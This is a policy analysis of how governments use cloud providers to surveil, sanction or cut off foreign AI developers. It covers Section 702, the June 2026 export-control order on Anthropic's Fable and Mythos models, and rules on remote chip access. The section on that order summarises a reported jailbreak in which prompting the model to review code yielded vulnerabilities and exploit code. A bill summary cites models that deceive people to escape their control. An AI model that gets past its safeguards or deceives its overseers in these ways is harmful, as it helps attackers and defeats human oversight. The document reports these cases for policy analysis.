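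A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be outside the United States. The law counts a company as a person, so a foreign AI developer could qualify if the agency expected to gain foreign intelligence from it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. A 2022 executive order allows the agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect national security, not to give American companies a competitive advantage. This limit would not protect many AI developers, since American officials now treat advanced AI as a national security matter.

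Providers must keep directives secret, so customers do not find out. A provider can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it and hold the company in contempt if it still refuses. Yahoo resisted under an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

Congress widened the range of companies subject to Section 702 in April 2024. The law already covered companies that rent out storage and computing, and Congress added any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The surveillance court had ruled that the old wording did not cover one company, which press reports identified as a data center operator. The change matters for AI because the company that owns a data center is often not the one that rents out the chips inside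 it. The Justice Department promised to use the wider definition only for the type of company in the court's ruling, but the law did not contain that limit.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on an extension. Surveillance continued because existing approvals and directives remain in force until they run out. The court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, though it has not published the order. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

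According to the Congressional Research Service, the court can still enforce directives after the repeal, and the repealed law still protects providers from lawsuits over them. In the Yahoo case, the court likewise enforced a directive after the law behind it had expired. Some commentators expected providers to resist directives after the repeal for fear that customers could sue them.

Renewal was still uncertain in early December 2026. Supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress met in January, but negotiators had not settled the question by November 18. Baratta (2026) wrote in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats on intelligence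 matters, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were still pushing for renewal before the new Congress met.

The main argument over Section 702 is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Foreign developers have little at stake in it, because the proposed warrant would not apply to searches for a French or Brazilian company's messages. They would be affected more if Section 702 expired. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. A laboratory run by a foreign state might meet that description, but an independent startup probably would not.

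### The proposed customer-identification rule

Subpoenas and directives are most useful to officials who already know whom they are looking for. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have let officials learn of foreign developers they had never heard of. According to the department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed one in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers, and President Biden signed the other, on AI, in October 2023.

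The Department of Commerce's proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of every foreign customer before opening an account. They would have collected the customer's address, means of payment and internet addresses, along with the names of anyone who owned at least a quarter of the customer or exercised substantial control over it, and kept these records for at least two years after the account closed. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to make the same checks. An American provider would have had to drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed its failings.

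The rule would also have required a provider to report any deal that could let a foreigner train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Providers would have made these reports without a judge's approval, even if they were exempt from the identity checks. The Commerce Department left the technical threshold for later. Biden's order had used 10²⁶ operations as a starting point, about twice as many as in the Paris developer's run.

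Companies objected to the cost, and some commenters thought skilled hackers would get around the checks. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a law firm's summary of the responses, reports a warning that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers. If they did, the government would lose sight of customers it wanted to watch. Commenters also asked the department to leave out American providers' foreign subsidiaries. The proposed definition of a US person mentions foreign branches but not subsidiaries, so it might have been unclear whether the checks applied to a developer that signed with, for example, an American provider's subsidiary in Luxembourg.

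The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as unfinished, and President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The 2021 order on hackers could still support the identity checks, but requiring reports on training runs would need a new legal basis. The Commerce Department now gets some of the same information through chip licenses. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a January 2026 rule requires certain exporters to name their customers' remote users in listed countries.

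### Chinese and European powers

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much broader than the American statutes. It requires citizens and companies to support, assist and cooperate with the intelligence services (quoted in Richard). The services can ask a company for help directly, without a court's approval. The law punishes obstruction but provides no procedure like the one Yahoo used to challenge its directive. The company must keep the work secret, so a developer in Malaysia that rents from Alibaba has no way to know whether Chinese officials have asked about it. China also publishes no count of targets.

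Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion in 2018 arguing that Chinese law could not force it to put spying devices in its equipment. Critics answered that the statute's wording matters less than whether a Chinese company could in practice refuse its government. This uncertainty hurts Chinese providers because they cannot prove to foreign customers that they could refuse government demands.

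European governments can also demand data from companies based elsewhere. An EU regulation on electronic evidence, adopted in 2023 to take effect in August 2026, allows authorities in one member state, only in criminal cases, to order data directly from any provider that offers services in the EU, wherever the provider stores it. French prosecutors, for example, could use it to obtain an American provider's records on a customer. Providers normally have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve orders for content.

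### Evidence that governments use these powers

Microsoft's lawyers have acknowledged that American law could require the company to hand over French customers' data. On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing about data that Microsoft holds for schools, town halls and other public bodies. Asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass the data to foreign authorities without France's agreement, he replied, "No, I can't guarantee that" (Brussels Signal, 2025). Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that he and a colleague also said the company would challenge American demands for European data.

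Carniaux added that such a transfer had never happened. That summer, Amazon said that no request since it began keeping count in 2020 had led it to give the US government content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. If these claims are right, American officials rarely use the Cloud Act to read foreign companies' files.

The two companies' assurances do not show what the government knows about foreign AI developers. Amazon's assurance covers only content, but the evidence of a training run is in the account and usage records. Companies may publish only broad ranges for the number of intelligence demands they receive, and the official count of Section 702 targets does not show how many are companies, let alone AI companies.

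There is little public evidence that the United States or China has used its cloud providers to watch foreign AI developers. American law also makes informal requests difficult, because a cloud provider generally may not volunteer a customer's records to the government except in emergencies and a few other cases. The US Treasury's use of SWIFT's payment records shows that American officials will use a hub for surveillance when they think the stakes are high enough, but in that case they were tracing terrorists' money.

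The closest known case involving a technology company is Huawei. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, showed in 2014 that the National Security Agency had broken into the company's servers in China and copied internal emails and the source code of some products. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's ties to the Chinese military and find ways into the equipment Huawei sold abroad. It had to hack in because Huawei ran its own servers. If Huawei had rented them from an American provider, the agency could have sent the provider a directive for the emails.

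## Cutting off named customers and cutting off all foreigners

A government that knows who rents from its cloud companies can order those companies to stop serving some customers. Usually it names the people or firms it wants cut off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and barred an American company from providing two of its AI models to any foreigner.

### How an order becomes a shutdown

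Officials need a law that covers the service, and then they must notify the provider. The two main American tools differ in how providers are notified. The Treasury publishes the names of people it sanctions, and every company has to check its customers against the list. The Commerce Department can write privately to a single company.

The provider's lawyers then decide what the order requires. Their reading can matter more than the official wording, because a provider has reason to block more than the order requires and lose some business rather than risk prosecution.

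Next, engineers disable the account, and the customer can no longer log in or reach its rented machines. Its files usually stay on the provider's disks, but the customer can't get to them. If the service is a finished model, the provider stops answering the customer's requests.

After being cut off, the target can go to court or ask the agency to reconsider, but the service normally stays off in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. A developer in the middle of a training run could lose weeks of work even if it eventually won.

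### Sanctions on named people and companies

The main American sanctions law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president forbid dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a public list of sanctioned people and organizations. American companies, including their foreign branches, may not provide anyone on the list with money, goods or services. Cloud hosting, email and access to an AI model are all services.

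The ban extends to any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half. If the Treasury sanctioned the founder of an AI lab in Paris who owned 60 percent of it, American cloud providers would have to drop the lab. If the founder owned only 20 percent, providers could keep the lab as a customer but could not serve the founder, who might log in to the lab's account every day. A cautious provider might close the account rather than monitor who uses it.

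The penalties encourage that caution. A company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know it was breaking the rules. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty per violation was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. People who break the law deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years.

In 2023 Microsoft paid the Treasury and Commerce departments more than $3.3 million over sales to sanctioned customers, most of them in Russia and Crimea. It had sold much of the software through resellers, who often did not tell it who the final customers were, and its screening missed some names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. The payment was small for Microsoft, but the law allowed a penalty of roughly $400 million. A provider that has been through such a case has little reason to take risks for one foreign account.

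Sanctioned people can ask the Treasury to remove them from the list, or sue. Courts usually defer to the government on national security, and cases can take years. The cloud provider could afford the lawyers but has little reason to sue on a customer's behalf.

### The prosecutor's email

President Trump used the emergency law against the International Criminal Court in February 2025, a few months after its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. His administration sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, first. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

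Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the court's sanctioned official. The two versions of events conflict less than they first appear to, because Khan lost his Microsoft account in both, and Microsoft's denial concerned everyone else at the court. It remains unclear whether Microsoft disabled the account or the court did so to protect the rest of its service.

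If the court itself removed Khan, then the threat to his account was enough to make the court enforce American sanctions on its own leader. An AI lab that depended on an American cloud would face the same choice if the US Treasury sanctioned its chief scientist.

Sanctions can also lead several companies to cut off the same person. The Trump administration sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025. He told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts. Expedia also canceled a reservation he had made for a hotel in France.

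### Nayara Energy and the European Union

The European Union has no hyperscaler, but in July 2025 its sanctions led an American company to cut off a customer in India. Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in Gujarat, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns almost half of it. The EU put Nayara on its sanctions list on July 18. A few days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams messaging.

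Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and that Microsoft was denying Nayara access to its own data even though Nayara had paid for its licenses. Microsoft restored the services within about a week, before the court had ruled. It said it was talking with the EU about keeping the service running. The lawsuit may have hastened the restoration, but Microsoft never publicly explained its decision.

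EU sanctions bind European companies, European citizens and anyone doing business inside the EU. They do not directly bind an American company serving an Indian customer in India. But Microsoft has subsidiaries, staff and data centers in Europe, and some of them may help serve customers elsewhere. The EU therefore had power over Microsoft even though it was neither the home government nor the host country.

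This qualifies the argument that only a cloud company's home government can exploit it. Any government with enough power over a provider's staff or revenue can pressure it to drop a customer. Few governments have that much power, though, and the home government still has the most, since a provider can leave a foreign market more easily than its own country. Nayara could also keep refining oil without its email, whereas an AI developer cannot work without its servers.

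### Cloud services to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Amazon and Microsoft stopped accepting new Russian customers, although no law yet required it. Governments later made some of these limits compulsory. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of certain business and industrial design software to Russian companies, and Microsoft told Russian customers that they would lose access to many of its cloud products in March 2024. In June 2024 the US Treasury banned Americans from providing cloud services for similar kinds of software to anyone in Russia, starting that September.

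The American measure shows that sanctions can reach everyone in a country, not only people on a list, though it exempts some customers and does not cover every cloud service. A provider can enforce such a ban reasonably well because billing and internet addresses show roughly where customers are, but an order based on citizenship is much harder to carry out.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations, its Project Glasswing partners, to use in defending computer systems.

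Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imposing export controls on both models. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the company now needed a license to offer them outside the United States or to foreigners inside it, and had to apply for each license individually. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported from Bloomberg's copy of the letter.

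The order covered companies incorporated abroad and everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. A Canadian engineer working in Seattle therefore counted as foreign, as did some of Anthropic's own researchers. A model company's American customers could also break the rules by accident. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that companies often build models into their internal software, so a foreign employee might use a controlled model without knowing it.

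Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that he was using the model at 5 p.m. and found it offline at 8 p.m. Anthropic had turned off both models for all customers, including Americans, and left its older models running.

An internet address can show that a customer is in Ohio, but not whether the customer is American. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to collect proof of citizenship or residence from a very large number of users, and business customers would have had to do the same for their staff. Anthropic could have blocked foreign countries within hours, but foreigners in the United States would still have had access. As the company read the order, shutting down completely was the only safe way to comply that evening.

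### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published its first explanation that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards.

According to the company, the officials had described the evidence only orally. It understood the technique as asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known weaknesses, which it said other public models could also find. It added that no tester had yet found a jailbreak that defeated Fable's safeguards across the board, and that companies would have to stop releasing new models if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

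Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The report that led to the order came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models on the same problems. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration.

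The second account made the incident sound somewhat more serious than the first, which had not mentioned any code for an attack. But if the tests with other models are right, blocking Fable did little to keep this ability from foreigners, who could get it from those models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a *New York Times* report cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* gives it some support. According to the report, some of the officials involved later considered the document that had alarmed them misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

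Amazon had closer ties to Anthropic than an ordinary outside tester would, since it invests in the company, rents it chips and resells its models. Working so closely with Anthropic let Amazon see the problem, and Amazon did more than any other company to set off the order.

### The government's reasons

Officials gave several explanations. One told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

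David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put more weight on Anthropic's behavior. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, which he thought could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

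Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, as the office that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026).

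These explanations would call for different solutions. A company can fix a jailbreak, and a government can strengthen its own computers in a few weeks. Distrust of a company's managers may last much longer. None of the explanations shows why foreigners in particular were the danger, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

The government had also examined Fable before its release. Anthropic said it had tested the safeguards with American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a research institute in Washington, argues that the United States disabled a model it had already reviewed, within 24 hours of a company's complaint. This criticism of the process is fair, but a review before release cannot find every jailbreak, and a government may reasonably change its mind when someone finds a new one.

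### The "is-informed" letter

The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning, so lawyers spent the first few days guessing at it. On June 16 Bloomberg published the letter, which was an *"is-informed" letter*. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses these to tell one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously export without one.

The bureau had mostly used these letters to stop companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, the letters often come before public rules on the same subject. They take effect at once, without the public comments that normally precede a regulation. Kessler told the House committee that the letters also do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which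 review ordinary license applications.

Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because a tool for stopping sales to specific buyers now covered almost everyone outside the United States. The regulation that Lutnick cited lets BIS notify companies individually, but it concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries that, in the text BIS published, includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that the department used this rule against every foreigner, and notes that the letter did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

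Lutnick also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That provision may better suit a new kind of AI model. The department would still have had to show that a foreigner who uses the model receives an export.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export law clearly covers a model's weights, which are technology, so sending them abroad would be an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. This rule could reach Anthropic's foreign employees who worked with the weights. Ordinary customers receive only the model's answers, not the weights.

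Rozenshtein suggests that the government might treat some of those answers as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for certain cyberattack tools might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves. To justify that, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was what the two sides disputed.

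The bureau's other option was to treat any use of the model as a release of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay gives several reasons to doubt that use counts as a release. The bureau said in 2016 that a person who could potentially see a technology had not necessarily received it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. In the closely comparable case of software, a company that gives a foreigner in the United States a finished program (object code) does not make a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer might partly reconstruct the source code from it.

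The government could answer that models are easier to copy than programs. In *distillation*, a developer asks a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If distillation lets a foreigner extract much of a model's ability, using a model becomes closer to receiving it. But this argument fits a customer who sends millions of questions much better than a nurse in Madrid who sends three.

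The House also weakened the government's case when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. As Rozenshtein points out, it would hardly have needed that bill if existing law already covered remote access.

Some lawyers defended the order. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case that export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details afterward. That is reasonable in an emergency, but only if someone eventually hears the arguments about those details.

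### The customer who sued

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product partly on Fable. On June 23, according to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and announced that it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it.

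Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also relied on the emergency powers law, which protects the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films. If a model's answers belong in that category, the government would have trouble using sanctions to withhold them from foreigners. The point is arguable, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay.

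Challenging an export control is harder than challenging most government decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people sue federal agencies over arbitrary decisions, but the US Code exempts most export control decisions from the act, including its rules on judicial review. Plaintiffs can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond what Congress authorized, but these claims are harder to win.

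A foreign customer would have a weaker case than Legion, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Spanish hospital could not make some of the arguments that an American company could. The government withdrew its order a week after Legion sued, so a court had little reason left to decide whether the order was lawful. Because no judge has rejected the department's theory, the department can use it again.

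### How access came back

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, writing that Anthropic could provide Mythos without a license to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and that Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it too. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the listed organizations as major American companies and government agencies. Fable remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

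This was possible because Mythos had few customers and Anthropic knew who they all were. The department could draw up a list of names, and Anthropic did not need to check the nationality of every user. For the general public, access could only be open to everyone or closed to everyone.

On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1, 19 days after turning it off. Foreign organizations had to wait longer for Mythos. Anthropic said on June 30 that it had restored the model to some American organizations and was still working with the government to extend access to the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

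In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more of the harmless requests people make when writing and debugging code. Anthropic said the government's testers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

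Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and "future models", according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and work with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry standard.

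Anthropic presented most of this as an extension of work it already did with the government, and it had long argued that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a clear law. But the order put the government in a stronger position to ask, and a temporary restriction on two models ended with commitments that also covered models Anthropic had not yet built.

The government sometimes limited access to a model without issuing an order. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had ways to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the government's voluntary process.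 The Anthropic letter will presumably make other companies more likely to agree when an official asks them for a delay.

### A kill switch or a clumsy safety measure

Many people outside the United States concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" for foreign users of American technology. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, argued that the order proved wrong those who had insisted the United States would never disrupt digital services to Europe. Politicians from the French left and right drew similar conclusions. In India, Kohli (2026) wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a model many businesses had built their work around had disappeared overnight.

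Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagrees, although he had criticized the order himself. He says the government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. It then turned to export controls because it had no other quick way to force a company to stop offering a model. The emergency powers law requires a largely foreign threat, and no American agency can recall AI software as regulators can recall a drug. Export controls apply to foreigners, so the order did too. In his view, the order singled out foreigners because of these legal limits, and its practical effect was the same in the United States as abroad.

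Reiners (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, written in October. He calls the shutdown a "kneejerk response" to the alleged jailbreak and argues that a government could coerce its allies in less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services.

The evidence favors this second reading of the government's motives. No official is known to have demanded anything from a foreign government in return for restoring access, and Washington gained nothing from Europe by the shutdown. The shutdown also affected American users, which would be strange if the aim was to attack foreign ones. Some observers suspected that the target was Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Even if they were right, the order would not have been an attack on Europe.

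Christakis's claim that Americans and foreigners suffered equally was true for Fable but only partly true for Mythos, because the organizations that regained access on June 26 were mainly American. European banks and hospitals that might have used Mythos to protect their systems had no similar way to regain access early.

The government's motives also matter less to a foreign customer than the loss of access, which lasted 19 days whatever Lutnick intended. The officials who issued the order did not have to consult any ally, and they kept the power to issue another. According to Reiners, the EU's top digital official asked Washington to guarantee future access to advanced American chips and AI models but did not get those guarantees. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American approach as volatile, which is a problem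 for customers even if nobody in Washington wishes them harm.

The main restraint on the government in June was the harm to Americans. Anthropic could not tell its American users from the rest, so the order also shut out American companies, and an American company sued. That restraint may weaken if model companies learn to check nationality reliably, because the Commerce Department could then issue the same order and leave American customers connected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig is already advising businesses to work out which of their employees and contractors are foreign and which systems those people can reach.

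## Licensing the use of rented chips

Chinese companies trained their own models on American chips that they rented from data center operators in Southeast Asia. American sanctions, which apply to people on a list, did not affect these companies, and neither did the June 2026 order, which applied to two finished models. Renting the chips was generally legal until November 19, 2026, when the Commerce Department began to require licenses for advanced chips in foreign data centers that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies.

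### Why renting escaped the controls on selling

American export law controls *items*, meaning goods, software and technology. A license may be necessary to send an item out of the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to change its use or user within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not count a rental as any of these. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay where they are, the operator still owns them, and only data crosses the border.

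BIS set out this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of software, allowing a company to let foreigners use a program on its American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

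These opinions predate today's large language models, and they mattered little until the United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. BIS later required a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, regardless of destination, and restated the requirement in May 2026. Alibaba therefore could not buy the chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia unless the seller had a license, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one. The main exceptions were rentals for military or intelligence work.

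### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers. *US Government Moves to Block Chinese Firms' Roundabout Use of AI Chips Abroad* (Hwang, 2026), a Korean news report, adds that Malaysia attracted many of these data centers with cheap land and power.

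Nobody publishes a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent. In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy uses reports of about 670,000 rented H100-equivalents to calculate that rentals would raise China's access to advanced compute by about 60 percent. On those figures, rentals would make up a little over a third of the new total. The Institute for Progress, another American research group, similarly estimated in October 2026 that rentals could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

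The IAPS percentage depends on the estimate of China's total compute. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, was about a third of China's compute, which implies a total near 2 million. Renting 670,000 chips would add about a third to that total, rather than IAPS's 60 percent. The two groups may be counting different chips or different years. On either calculation, Chinese companies could get about as much compute by renting legally as by smuggling.

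### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to limit this compute with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended license requirements for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies faced few limits, countries under an American arms embargo remained shut out, and most others could import only limited amounts.

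The rule left rentals outside the definition of an export, but a cap on the chips in Malaysia would also have limited how many a Chinese company could rent there. BIS put a new control on the weights of the most powerful closed models. A cloud provider therefore risked helping a customer break the law if the customer used its machines to train a controlled model and then sent the model abroad. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), providers facing this risk were to ask about the customer's plans and apply for a license if necessary.

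Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the chip industry and from allied governments that disliked their place in the tiers. The administration promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. Meanwhile, companies could not be sure which parts of the older guidance still applied.

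### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress worked on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license remote access to a controlled item as it licenses exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

The Senate has its own bill, S. 3519, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in December 2025. It went to the Banking Committee and had moved no further by June 2026. On December 3, 2026, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, endorsed including a group of chip bills in the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Those bills would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. The defense bill is probably the last chance for S. 3519, which lapses when the new Congress meets in January.

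The two versions differ mainly in which cloud services they cover. The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) covers only rented infrastructure, and only when the customer answers to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The commerce secretary would also have to find that the use of the chips had shown a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's examples include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, carries out automated cyberattacks, or deceives people to escape their control. The power would expire after ten years.

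IAPS considers licensing only bare servers too narrow. A Chinese developer could train the same model on a managed platform, so IAPS recommends covering platforms as well. The House text appears to extend to finished software, so it could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. The Commerce Department lacked that clear authority in June 2026, when it restricted access to Anthropic's models. IAPS does not oppose granting this power, but urges Congress to set careful limits if it does so.

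### What the November 2026 rule controls

The administration acted before Congress did. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on November 19, the day it was published. BIS skipped the usual public comment period before issuing the rule but is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.

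BIS also publicly attributed the rule to others, describing the text in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Days earlier, Axios had reported that President Trump had ordered stronger action against chip smuggling and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was holding it up. Whatever the reason, BIS apparently did not want credit for the rule, though it must now judge the license applications.

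The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, can require a license to supply the chips but not to rent them out. Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 5,000 Nvidia chips and plans to rent 2,000 of them to ByteDance. The seller needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing to a company headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on that list, and BIS added Macau. BIS will review applications case by case.

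The operator might instead buy the chips to serve Malaysian banks and rent 2,000 of them to ByteDance a year later. Under the rule, this change of use counts as a transfer inside Malaysia, so the operator needs a license even though the chips never move. The same applies to an owner who bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with an American company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

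Data centers that served such customers before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which means the United States can refuse to let an operator in Johor buy more machines, even though it cannot switch off the ones already there.

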